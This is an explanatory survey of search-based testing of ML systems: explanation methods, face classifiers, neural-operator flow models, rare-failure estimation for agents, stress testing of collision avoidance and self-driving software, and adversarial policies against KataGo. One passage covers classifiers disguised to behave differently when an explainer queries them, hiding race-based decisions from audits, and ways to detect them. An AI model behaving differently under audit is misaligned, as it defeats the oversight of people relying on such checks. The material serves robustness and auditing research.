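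A search that tests only the label can miss this weakness, because the direction that most changes an explanation may be perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction. Noise can also change the explanation without changing the label. *NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023) tested the VGG-16 network with changes found by search and with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. Both shifted the network's heat maps, but the noise did not easily cause a wrong label.

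Ghorbani and colleagues do not consider the explanation methods broken, because an importance map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and that sensitivity does differ at the altered input. The problem arises when a doctor or lender treats the map as a stable account of why the model gave its answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, still concludes that a small change can make an importance map nearly arbitrary while barely changing the prediction.

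### Explaining a decision by the smallest change that flips it

A counterfactual explanation uses search openly. It tells a person what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise, for example that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements about automated decisions. To find one, they search for an input x′ that minimises

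λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where y′ is the desired output, d measures the distance from the original input x, and λ rises until the output is close enough to y′. They note that an adversarial example is essentially the same thing under another name.

An adaptive search can find a dependence that an average over noise cancels out. Suppose a medical model gives a patient with blood pressure x a score of (x − 120)²/100 and flags scores above 9, which correspond to readings below 90 or above 150. For a patient at 120, a random increase in blood pressure raises the score as much as a decrease of the same size. A straight line fitted to these scores has a slope of zero, as if blood pressure did not matter. An adaptive search finds that a reading just above 150 would change the decision.

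Averages also depend on the size of the neighbourhood. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to one curve over several ranges around the same point, and some sloped up and others down. One line predicted that the score would fall to −10 at an input of −2.5, but the true score there was 91.5. A search found that an input of 2.15 worked.

They also trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grades and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Then, for each student, they searched for the smallest change that would give an average prediction.

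| Student | LSAT score | Race | Smallest change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.0 | White | LSAT of 34.0 |
| 2 | 48.0 | White | LSAT of 32.4 |
| 3 | 28.0 | Black | LSAT of 33.5, and white |
| 4 | 28.5 | Black | LSAT of 35.8, and white |
| 5 | 18.3 | White | LSAT of 34.9 |

The results for students 3 and 4 show that the network's predictions depended on race. The results for the other three students do not show that race was irrelevant to their predictions, since a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

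The method's main weakness is that many different changes can flip the same decision. In the blood pressure example, either a reading just below 90 or one just above 150 would flip it. Which change counts as smallest also depends on how the tester measures distance. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared distance, the search tended to alter earlier grades, because these vary over a smaller range than exam scores. It produced grade averages of −1.6 for student 2 and 8.4 for student 5, both impossible. Dividing each change by the typical spread of its column produced the results in the table.

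Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. These help someone who wants to know what to change, but a company that chooses which ones to disclose could leave out any that mention race. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to work better than explanations of individual decisions for uncovering systematic bias.

Counterfactuals can be as unrealistic as random changes. Before Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. For photographs, the smallest change is usually a faint alteration to thousands of pixels, which explains nothing to the person who receives it. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals will not be reliable for images until researchers can describe what makes an image realistic.

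### Making the queries more realistic

The obvious defence against the attack by Slack and colleagues is to query the model only on records that could be real. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) takes this approach. Its title refers to the Volkswagen cars that ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Carmichael and Scheirer review three other methods that take the same approach. Neighbourhood SHAP fills gaps from similar records, EMaP makes changes that better preserve the shape of the data, and CLIME follows constraints hand-written by an expert. All three weaken the attack, but CLIME works only with discrete data, and it is unclear whether Neighbourhood SHAP keeps the useful properties of SHAP.

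Realistic queries make a model harder to disguise, but they also make it harder to separate the effects of features that occur together. Suppose that a model returns the value of column A, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and that column B always equals A. For a record with 1 in both columns, the answer is 0.5 above average. If SHAP fills in missing entries realistically, knowing B reveals A, so each column gets a weight of 0.25 even though changing B alone never affects the output. Filling in the entries independently correctly gives A the full 0.5 and B nothing, but it also creates records in which A and B differ, which a disguised model can detect as fake. Tests that use a generator to keep altered inputs realistic face the same trade-off.

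Carmichael and Scheirer kept the ordinary explainers and added a check for disguised models. Their method compares the model's answer to each query with its answers on the most similar real records. If the model is disguised, many of these answers don't match, because a different classifier is responding to the queries. The method discards the mismatched queries and draws new ones until it has enough.

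On the same three datasets, this again revealed race as an important factor in the disguised COMPAS classifier. It could also detect disguised models, but with LIME the gap between honest and disguised models was small. An honest COMPAS classifier had a suspicion score of 0.11 and a disguised Communities and Crime classifier 0.12, so only a threshold between those scores separated every honest model from every disguised one. With SHAP, honest models scored at most 0.00 and disguised ones at least 0.12. These experiments used the attack as Slack and colleagues had designed it, so they do not show how well the method would work against a company that had prepared for it.

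Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, reproduced the COMPAS results almost exactly, then tried multiplying each feature's LIME weight by its SHAP weight. They hoped to benefit from the explainers' different weaknesses: SHAP begins to fail against a fairly poor detector but deteriorates slowly, while LIME fails only against a better detector, but abruptly. The product worked until the detector was fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.75, and then deteriorated gradually.

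Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they used detectors built for LIME or SHAP alone and did not build one for the combination. The evaluations of many image defences that later failed had the same gap. Multiplying the weights also has an obvious weakness, because a disguise that pushes either of a feature's weights to zero makes their product zero and so removes the feature.

### Using search to build the explanation

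Tsigos and colleagues used an adaptive search to improve explainers that normally rely on random masks. They studied a network that detects deepfakes, which are faces altered by AI. They searched for a barely visible change that made the detector classify a fake image as real. The explainer then replaced patches of the fake with the matching patches from the changed version, instead of greying or blurring them.

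To judge the explanations, they attacked only the one, two or three patches that each explainer ranked highest. The detector's accuracy should fall sharply if it relies on those patches. When LIME used searched replacements, attacks on its top patches lowered accuracy by 10.5 percentage points more, on average, than they did without the search. For one of the four kinds of fake, in which software had altered the expression around the mouth, attacking the top three patches left the detector with 5.6% accuracy instead of 19.7%. SHAP's explanations also improved, while RISE's improved for two kinds of fake and got worse for the other two. The search raised the number of queries LIME needed per image from 200 to 2,081.

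The same search method produced both the replacements and the attacks used in the evaluation. Tsigos and colleagues see no overlap, because the first search altered the whole image and the second only the chosen patches. But some of the gain may still reflect patches that are easy to exploit with this kind of search. In experiments by Kindermans and Staats, barely visible changes found by search were enough to take images off the data manifold. So although the replacements look realistic to people, a detector may respond to them in ways it never would to an ordinary photograph.

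## Changing a few named inputs: a face classifier and four flow models

Two models can be equally accurate on a test set and still depend on different properties of the input. Changing one property at a time can reveal the difference. This is easy when the inputs are separate measurements, as in a model of fluid flow, but no single pixel in a photograph shows whether a person wears glasses. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) therefore uses an image generator to produce the photographs. Its tool, Detect, adjusts numbers inside the generator that control the attributes of a face.

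They criticise earlier test generators for changing many features at once, for example by adding noise to the whole image, because it is then unclear which change caused a failure. But they did not run a noise test for comparison, so their experiments do not measure how much such a test would have missed.

### From a generated face to a spurious feature

The generator is StyleGAN, a network that turns random numbers into realistic pictures. Inside it are 9,088 adjustable numbers called channels. Ideally, each channel controls one visible attribute, such as the height of the eyebrows or the strength of the light. For a classifier that detects glasses, the procedure is:

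1. Generate a face and record the classifier's score for "eyeglasses".
2. Rank the channels by how strongly the score reacts to each, using gradients averaged over ten slightly noisy copies of the channel values. Keep the top 15 in each coarse or middle layer of the generator and the top 5 in each fine layer.
3. Push each of these channels separately, by a fixed step, in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence. If the score changes by more than 40%, the channel is influential.
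4. Show a vision-language model the original face, the new face and a map of the differences, and ask whether glasses have appeared or disappeared. A majority vote over several faces decides whether the channel is relevant. An influential channel that is irrelevant to the task is spurious.
5. For each relevant channel, adjust the size of the push by hill climbing, which keeps trial changes that bring the face closer to the decision boundary.
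6. Ask the vision-language model to label these boundary faces, since the correct answer may have changed.

Chen and colleagues ranked the channels using gradients in 6 seconds. They also tried ranking them by changing each channel slightly and measuring the effect, which needs no access to the classifier's internals. This took 140 seconds, and changing the channels it selected lowered the score only about a tenth as much.

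A spurious channel may not cause an error. If the score for "eyeglasses" falls from 10 to 5, the 50% drop exceeds the 40% threshold, but the classifier's probability only falls from 99.995% to 99.3%.

### Two accurate classifiers with different cues

Chen and colleagues tested two classifiers on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. One was a ResNet-50 with all its layers trained on these faces. The other was a vision transformer that kept most of its weights from earlier training, so only its new final layers were trained on them. The table shows their results from 88 generated faces, counting only channels that mattered for more than one face.

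| | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on eyeglasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential changes to relevant attributes | 329 | 55 |
| Influential changes to spurious attributes | 86 | 113 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share of influential channels | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The ResNet's main spurious cues were fairly specific, such as the style of the frames, the height of the eyebrows and clothing. The transformer responded more to the width and contour of the face, the lighting and the exposure. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transformer's frozen weights kept it from adapting to the task. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two networks also differ in design and earlier training.

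The shares of 0.65 and 0.41 are less certain than they look, because some channels are counted as both relevant and spurious. The ResNet's two groups add up to 104 channels, but the study counts only 94 in total, so at least 10 must be in both. The transformer's groups add up to 95, but the total is 60, so at least 35 must be in both. Presumably the judging model called these channels relevant on some faces and irrelevant on others. Counting changes instead of channels gives 79% for the ResNet and 33% for the transformer, so the difference between them remains. But the transformer's figures leave out 390 of its 450 influential channels, because each mattered for no more than one face.

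Equally accurate models often differ in this way. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) cites a 2001 experiment in which the statistician Leo Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting values. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving "a different picture". *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls it decision-basis multiplicity when equally accurate models give the same answer to an input but base it on different features.

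Stress tests can expose these differences even between models with similar test accuracy. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) describes experiments on models that mostly differed only in their random starting weights. Their test accuracy was nearly identical, but their stress-test results varied more, sometimes ten times as much. A second ResNet-50 trained from another random start might therefore not have a relevant share of 0.65.

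### Comparisons and repair

Mimicry, an earlier tool, also searches inside StyleGAN for images near the decision boundary. It mixes the internal values of images from different classes, so many attributes change at once. On the glasses task, Detect changed the picture about a third as much as Mimicry did and ended closer to the boundary, at 0.035 compared with 2.996 on the study's measure. Detect took 1.3 seconds per face, compared with 97 for Mimicry, though that apparently excludes the 6 seconds Detect spends ranking channels.

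Mimicry did better than Detect when the answer depended on the whole picture. On gender classification, it ended 1.867 from the boundary, compared with 2.442 for Detect. A simpler version of Detect that skips the relevance check got closer to the boundary on gender, at 0.566, but Mimicry beat it on cars, and there was no clear winner on dog breeds.

The other comparison was with SpRAy, which makes a heat map of the pixels that supported each answer and then groups similar maps. A shortcut should show up as a separate group. On the glasses task, most maps formed a continuous spread and highlighted the area around the eyes. Such a map cannot show whether a classifier is responding to the glasses or to the eyebrows just above them. Chen and colleagues conclude that SpRAy does not reliably find spurious cues of this kind. However, they had to write their own version of SpRAy, they judged its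 output by eye, and they had no list of known spurious cues to check either tool against.

They then tried to repair the ResNet by retraining its final layer on a mixture of 80% original photographs and 20% generated faces. Accuracy on held-out generated boundary faces rose from 0.935 to 1.000, while accuracy on real test photographs stayed at 0.997. The same vision-language model labelled the generated faces for both training and testing, so the perfect score shows agreement with that model, including any mistakes it makes consistently. They do not report the relevant share after the repair, so it is unclear whether the network now relies less on eyebrows or clothing.

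The method also depends on how well the generator separates attributes. Chen and colleagues cite a separation score of 0.75 for the channels they used, compared with 0.54 for the internal values that Mimicry mixes. Because the separation is imperfect, a channel that moves the eyebrows may also slightly alter the glasses frames. If the judging model fails to detect the change to the frames, it will wrongly label the channel spurious. The opposite error is also possible. They count a channel as relevant when it clearly changes the glasses and ignore small side effects, but the classifier may have been responding to one of those.

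The judging model agreed with people less often about relevance than about whether a face had glasses. Changing one channel at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two channels change together, such as a failure on faces with raised eyebrows in dim light.

### Four models of a heat exchanger

Engineering models don't require separating attributes, because each input is already a named quantity. In March 2026, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues tested four neural models that predict the flow in a heat exchanger, in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. The models are neural operators, which take a function as input, such as the heat along a wall, and return another function, such as the pressure throughout a channel. Their predictions take about two milliseconds and replace simulations that take 45 to 90 minutes.

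Each model receives 102 numbers: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat entering at 100 points along a wall. It returns the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. On 310 simulations held back from training, all four models had average errors between 1.3% and 1.5%.

Roy and colleagues then looked for changes to one, three, five or ten inputs that would move a model's output by more than 30%. Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. They used differential evolution, an adaptive search that needs no gradients:

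1. Create a population of random candidates, each of which names the inputs to change and their new values.
2. Run the model on each candidate and measure how far the output moves.
3. Build new candidates by taking the best one so far and adding a scaled difference between two others.
4. Replace an old candidate if its successor moves the output further.
5. Repeat for up to 150 generations.

For comparison, they made 50 random changes to each test case, with the same number of altered inputs and the same limits on their values. The table gives the share of cases in which the output moved by more than 30%. The effective dimension, explained below, measures how many inputs a model is sensitive to.

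| Model | Test error | Effective dimension | One input, search | Three inputs, search | Three inputs, random | Ten inputs, search | Ten inputs, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 31.9 | 9.4% | 13.1% | 0.3% | 36.1% | 0.6% |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 31.3 | 8.6% | 22.6% | 0.0% | 62.3% | 1.6% |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 4.35 | 17.1% | 94.5% | 1.0% | 100% | 8.7% |
| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 1.02 | 24.5% | 25.2% | 1.9% | 29.6% | 8.7% |

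When three inputs were changed, the search moved S-DeepONet past the threshold in 94.5% of cases, compared with 1.0% for random changes. The test errors do not show this difference between the models.

The gap between search and random changes is partly due to the number of model runs each uses. When three inputs change, the search uses 120 candidates for up to 150 generations, so it can run the model about 18,000 times, compared with 50 for the random test. If one allowed change in 1,000 passed the threshold, 50 random draws would have a 5% chance of finding one, and 18,000 would be almost certain to. When only one input changes, a tester can replace both methods by trying ten values for each of the 102 inputs. This takes 1,020 runs, compared with up to 6,000 for the search.

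The choice of search also affected which model looked safest. In a smaller comparison with three altered inputs, PGD moved NOMAD past the threshold in 30% of cases and S-DeepONet in only 6%. Differential evolution did so in 22% of cases for NOMAD and 94% for S-DeepONet. A tester who ran only PGD would have concluded that S-DeepONet was steadier than NOMAD.

### How concentrated the sensitivity is

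To explain the differences, Roy and colleagues measured how strongly the whole output responds to a tiny change in each input. If sᵢ is the size of the response to input i, the effective perturbation dimension is

d_eff = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ².

The measure equals 1 if only one input has any effect, and 100 if 100 inputs have equal effects. For four inputs with sensitivities of 3, 1, 1 and 1, it equals 6²/12 = 3 rather than 4, because it gives less weight to the weaker inputs.

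S-DeepONet's value of 4.35 means that about four inputs account for most of its sensitivity, which helps explain why changing three was usually enough. The sensitivity of MIMONet and NOMAD is spread over about 32 inputs, so a search can shift their outputs further by changing more inputs.

POD-DeepONet is sensitive almost entirely to one input. Changing ten inputs instead of one therefore barely helps the search, but it helps the random test because a draw of ten inputs is ten times as likely to include the sensitive one. Random changes passed the threshold in 0.6% of cases with one input and 8.7% with ten.

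A model with a low effective dimension is easy to move only if its sensitive inputs also have large effects. Roy and colleagues give two explanations for POD-DeepONet's limited movement. The more convincing one is that the model builds each field from 32 fixed patterns, which limits how far its output can move. They also attribute the limited movement partly to low average sensitivity, which is 0.0003 for POD-DeepONet, 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.0022 for the other two models. But this average covers all 102 inputs, nearly all of which have almost no effect on POD-DeepONet. Its one important input must have a sensitivity of about 0.03, compared with a combined sensitivity (the square root of Σ sᵢ²) that works out at about 0.04 for each of the other models.

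MIMONet and NOMAD have almost the same effective dimension and average sensitivity, but when the search changed ten inputs, it succeeded on 36.1% of cases for one and 62.3% for the other. Both measures describe the response to tiny changes, while the search could make large ones.

### When the true flow changes too

The figure of 94.5% is not an error rate. Roy and colleagues define error as

E = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

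where x is the original input, x′ is the changed one and f is the model. This is the distance between the model's new prediction and its old one. They did not rerun the simulation for the changed inputs, so the true flow may have moved as well. Suppose that the correct output is the square of the input. If the input falls from 1 to 0.8, a perfect model's output falls from 1 to 0.64, and the formula gives an error of 36%.

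They also prove that an accurate model must share the real flow's sensitivity, and conclude that accuracy makes a model vulnerable. By the same theorem, a perfect model would fail their test whenever the true flow changed by more than 30%. The changes to the inputs could also be large, up to almost three standard deviations for an input that started near one end of its range.

Even so, some of the movement must be error. With three inputs changed, the search moved S-DeepONet's predictions by more than 40% in 77.7% of cases, but never moved the other three models' predictions that far. If all four had matched the true flow, their largest movements would have been about the same. Either S-DeepONet's predictions change too much or the others' change too little. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses disagreement itself as a test, looking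 for the cheapest intervention on which two candidate models give different answers.

The training data makes large errors plausible. In all 1,546 simulations, the heat along the wall followed the same smooth curve, half of a sine wave, and only the speed, the temperature and the scale of the curve varied. Changing a single point on the wall puts a spike in the curve, and neither the training data nor the accuracy test included such spikes.

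To measure the error directly, a tester has to compute the correct answer for the changed input. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (Sun, 2025) includes this calculation in the search.

This makes a large difference. Sun tested a neural operator on Burgers' equation, a simple one-dimensional model of fluid flow, and measured the true error at the inputs each search found. With the largest budget, a search that maximised the change in the model's own output reached an average error of 0.099, while a search that used the equation solver at every step reached 0.726. The heat-exchanger search maximised the change in output, so it may have counted correct responses as errors and missed the inputs with the largest real errors.

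Assuming that the correct answer stays the same when the input changes can also spoil training. When Sun trained the Burgers model on random changes and kept the old answers, a later search raised its loss by 0.0428, compared with 0.0092 for the original model. With new answers from the solver, the increase was 0.0080 after training on random changes and 0.0031 after training on changes found by search.

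Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, three members of the heat-exchanger team, have since used a solver in this way. Their paper *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) also studied Burgers' equation and let a search add a smooth bump to the input. The average error was 3.27% on unaltered inputs and 12.15% under search, this time measured against the correct answer for the changed input. Adding random bumps to the training data reduced the error under search to 4.53%, and choosing the bumps by search reduced it to 1.74%. Both kinds of training used 600 simulations. These are preliminary results from single runs, and the final test used the same kind of search that chose the training bumps.

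## Agents: a simulated humanoid, a simulated driver and a Go program

An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, each of which affects what it faces next. Testers can see directly whether a simulated agent fell over or crashed, whereas with the heat exchanger they had to run another simulation to tell whether a changed prediction was an error. But a well-trained agent may fail so rarely that finding a failure by random testing takes longer than training did. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured how much of that time a search could save.

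The agents were trained for two tasks. In the first, the agent must keep a simulated human body standing, and it fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. The tester chooses the starting pose from recordings of another agent that had stayed upright, so it is possible to keep standing from every pose. In the second, the agent drives a car in the racing game TORCS and fails if it hits a wall. The tester sets the shape of the track with 12 numbers.

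The typical humanoid agent trained for just under 300,000 episodes (runs from start to finish) and then fell about once in 110,000 random starts. A tester who tried 10,000 random starts would have a 91% chance of seeing no fall. The 3/n rule would then give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, about 33 times the true rate. Even a test with as many episodes as the training would have a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall.

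### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Most of the searches described so far rely on a score that shows whether a change has brought the model closer to an error. But the humanoid test returns only "fell" or "did not fall", and the result is almost always "did not fall". Uesato and colleagues therefore used the agent's training history, which included the poses from which earlier versions had fallen. Those versions fell far more often.

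1. During training, record each start, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed, and how much randomness the training procedure was adding to the agent's actions.
2. Train a small network on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given start.
3. Draw a batch of starts from the ordinary distribution, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
4. Run the agent only on the start with the highest predicted probability of failure.
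5. If the agent succeeds, draw a new batch and repeat.

The search uses only starts that a random test could have drawn, so it cannot leave the range of realistic inputs. It saves time because running the predictor on a start is much faster than running the simulator from it. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find a first failure, for the median of five agents.

| Choice of starts | Driving | Humanoid |
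|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Starts that caused failures in training | not useful | 10,000 |
| Highest predicted risk in each batch | 5 | 33 |

Random testing of the humanoid would take 77 hours on average to find a fall. The adaptive search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Batches ten times as large reduced the median from 33 episodes to 11.

Replaying old failures is simpler, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. An agent can learn to handle the poses that once made it fall and still have the underlying weakness. For driving, hardly any of the training tracks belonged to the test distribution, because the agents had trained on sharper turns.

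### Getting a failure rate from a search

If a search finds a fall in 33 episodes, the agent's failure rate is not one in 33, because the search chose risky starts on purpose. Importance sampling corrects for such a choice. The tester draws starts from a proposal distribution that favours risky ones, then gives each failure a weight that undoes the favouring:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ wₜ cₜ, with wₜ = p(xₜ)/q(xₜ).

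Here cₜ is 1 if the agent fails in run t and 0 if it succeeds, p(x) is the probability of start x under the ordinary distribution, and q(x) is its probability under the proposal.

Suppose that 1% of starting poses are awkward, and that the agent falls once in 100 runs from these poses and once in a million from the rest. The true failure rate is then about one in 10,000, so 10,000 random runs would produce one fall on average. If the tester instead starts half of the runs from awkward poses, about 50 of those 5,000 runs end in a fall. Awkward poses are 50 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so each of these falls has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/10,000, which is still one in 10,000 but is based on about 50 falls instead of one.

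How far to favour risky starts depends on f(x), the probability that the agent fails from start x. Apart from a constant, the variance of one weighted result is

Σ p(x)² f(x)/q(x),

and this is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)·√f(x). In the example, the square root gives almost exactly half of the runs to awkward poses, and the tester needs about a twenty-fifth as many runs as random testing for the same precision. A proposal proportional to p(x)·f(x) would give them 99% of the runs. That would be no more precise than random testing, because a rare fall from an ordinary pose would have a weight of about 100 and could swamp the rest.

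Nobody knows f exactly, so Uesato and colleagues used the predictor's estimate. They drew starts from the ordinary distribution and kept each with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. An inaccurate predictor makes the estimated failure rate less precise, but it is still right on average as long as every start that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected.

They then counted how many runs each method needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence.

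| Task | Random testing | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

These savings, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because a search can stop at the first weakness while an estimate has to account for all of them.

The estimates also help choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues looked for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, taken from different points in training. Limited to 500,000 episodes, random testing found no failures in 36 versions, so it could not rank them. Importance sampling picked a version that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would have picked. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so choosing the last version would not have worked either.

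### When old failures are a poor guide

The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures. The predictor has to identify which starts are riskier than others, but it doesn't have to predict how often the final agent fails, since multiplying every predicted risk by the same number changes neither the search nor the estimate. If training removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictions would lead the tester to the wrong starts.

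Suppose that the agent in the example also falls every time from one in every 10,000 poses, and that its predecessors handled these poses well. This doubles the true failure rate to about two in 10,000. The predictor treats these poses as ordinary, so they come up about once in 20,000 runs. The method is right on average over many tests, but a tester who makes 10,000 runs has a 60% chance of missing all of these poses and reporting half the true rate. If one does come up, its weight of nearly 2 raises the estimate to about three in 10,000.

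*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a study of language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even as the test finds more failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an artificial example with three separate failure regions. Other adaptive methods easily miss the third, which biases their estimates.

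One safeguard is to draw some starts from the ordinary distribution, as *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does with language models. If a tenth of the starts come from that distribution, no failure can have a weight above 10. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a similar mixture for the Go2 robot, which fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 runs. At that rate, random testing would need around 280,000 runs to collect 100 failures.

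Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside the importance sampling and trusting the random test if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. Their humanoid predictor also tended to predict higher risk for poses unlike any in its records. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) instead corrects the predictor during the test by retraining it when there are many new results and reweighting its predictions when there are few. A poor initial predictor can still slow this down.

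*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) takes a simpler approach to testing agents that rarely fail. It assumes that failures lie close together and prioritizes the hardest tasks, but spreads the tests out in case some failures lie elsewhere.

### Searching for the most likely accident

Engineers who want to fix a system may care less about its total failure rate than about how it is most likely to fail. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee and colleagues present a search for the most likely failures. They applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft.

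The search looks for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), it influences the aircraft indirectly, by choosing the starting values of the simulator's random number generators, which determine how the sensors, aircraft and pilots behave. The search learns by trial and error. It has to produce a near collision, and its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of what just happened. Adding these logarithms gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole path, so the most probable path to a near collision has the highest total reward.

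For example, suppose a sensor's errors are normally distributed, and either one error of four standard deviations or four successive errors of one standard deviation would cause a collision. Each error lowers the log-probability by half the square of its size in standard deviations, which gives a total of 8 in the first case and 2 in the second. The four small errors are therefore about 400 times as likely as one large error and three readings with no error.

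Lee and colleagues tested encounters involving two or three aircraft, compared ACAS X with the system it was meant to replace, and reported the results to the ACAS X developers. A recent review, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), points out that neither stress tests nor estimates of failure rates can guarantee safety, because they do not cover every possible encounter. Researchers have since applied the method to other vehicles, including ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

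In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle merges into the truck's lane while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared random noise with adaptive stress testing and with a noise-generating diffusion model, which they repeatedly retrained on the noise sequences that had brought the vehicles closest together.

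| Source of the noise | Runs | Runs ending in a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% | not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Adaptive stress testing was by far the cheapest way to find a collision, at about 2 cents of computing compared with 52 for the diffusion model. But its collisions were all much alike, and the noise that caused them was far less probable. The method was rewarded for probable noise but penalized for every run without a collision, and these two incentives conflicted. When Warner and colleagues cut the penalty from 10,000 to 1,000 in a preliminary trial, the collision rate fell from 96% to 72% and the noise became more probable.

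The diffusion model found only nine collisions, but they were more varied, and the noise was about as probable as in random runs. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked in time, so only five were the planner's fault. An engineer who wants failures typical of real use would learn more from these nine than from the hundreds that stress testing found. But they are typical only relative to the assumed noise distribution, which Warner and colleagues set as an upper limit for acceptable sensors and did not measure on real ones.

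Random noise was enough to make a simpler driver, the Intelligent Driver Model, crash in 40.1% of runs. This model is a standard formula for how cars follow each other.

### An opponent trained to beat one Go program

In a game, researchers can run the search by training an opponent to exploit one particular player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, targeting KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

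Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Search is measured in visits, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is better than any human from about 128 visits per move.

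The opponent started from random play and played against fixed copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but could not see the network's weights or gradients. The rules of Go served as the perturbation budget, since the opponent could only place stones or pass.

The first successful opponent won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without tree search, by getting it to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the opponent was then ahead under the computer scoring rules KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues prevented this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. That opponent then lost every game, so they trained another against the protected program. The new opponent exploited a different weakness and beat KataGo both with and without the rule.

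| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the opponent took 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

The opponent was still a poor Go player. A Go novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public server. It beat KataGo only because it had learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes.

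### Random and scripted opponents

Wang and colleagues also tested four simple opponents that did not learn. One played random legal moves, one played random moves as near the edge of the board as possible, one filled the board in a spiral, and one mirrored KataGo's moves. Playing white, the edge player won 45% of its games against KataGo without search. It won mostly because white receives bonus points for moving second and because KataGo passed too early. None of the four did well once KataGo used at least 4 visits or the passing rule was in place.

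An earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to both the random player and the edge player. Random moves were therefore enough to expose that version's passing fault, but they could not reveal the second weakness.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) compares random and targeted removal of some of the available moves in simpler games, using agents that learned by playing against themselves. In the smallest version of Leduc poker, which has 50 possible states, targeted removal did 2.2 times as much harm as random removal. In a version with 5,531 states, it did 4.8 times as much.

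### Why KataGo misjudges circular groups

The second opponent won by capturing a large KataGo group that formed a closed loop. It first built a small group that looked lost and let KataGo surround it, then slowly surrounded KataGo's loop from outside. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, even someone who had played for a few months might have found the move to save the group.

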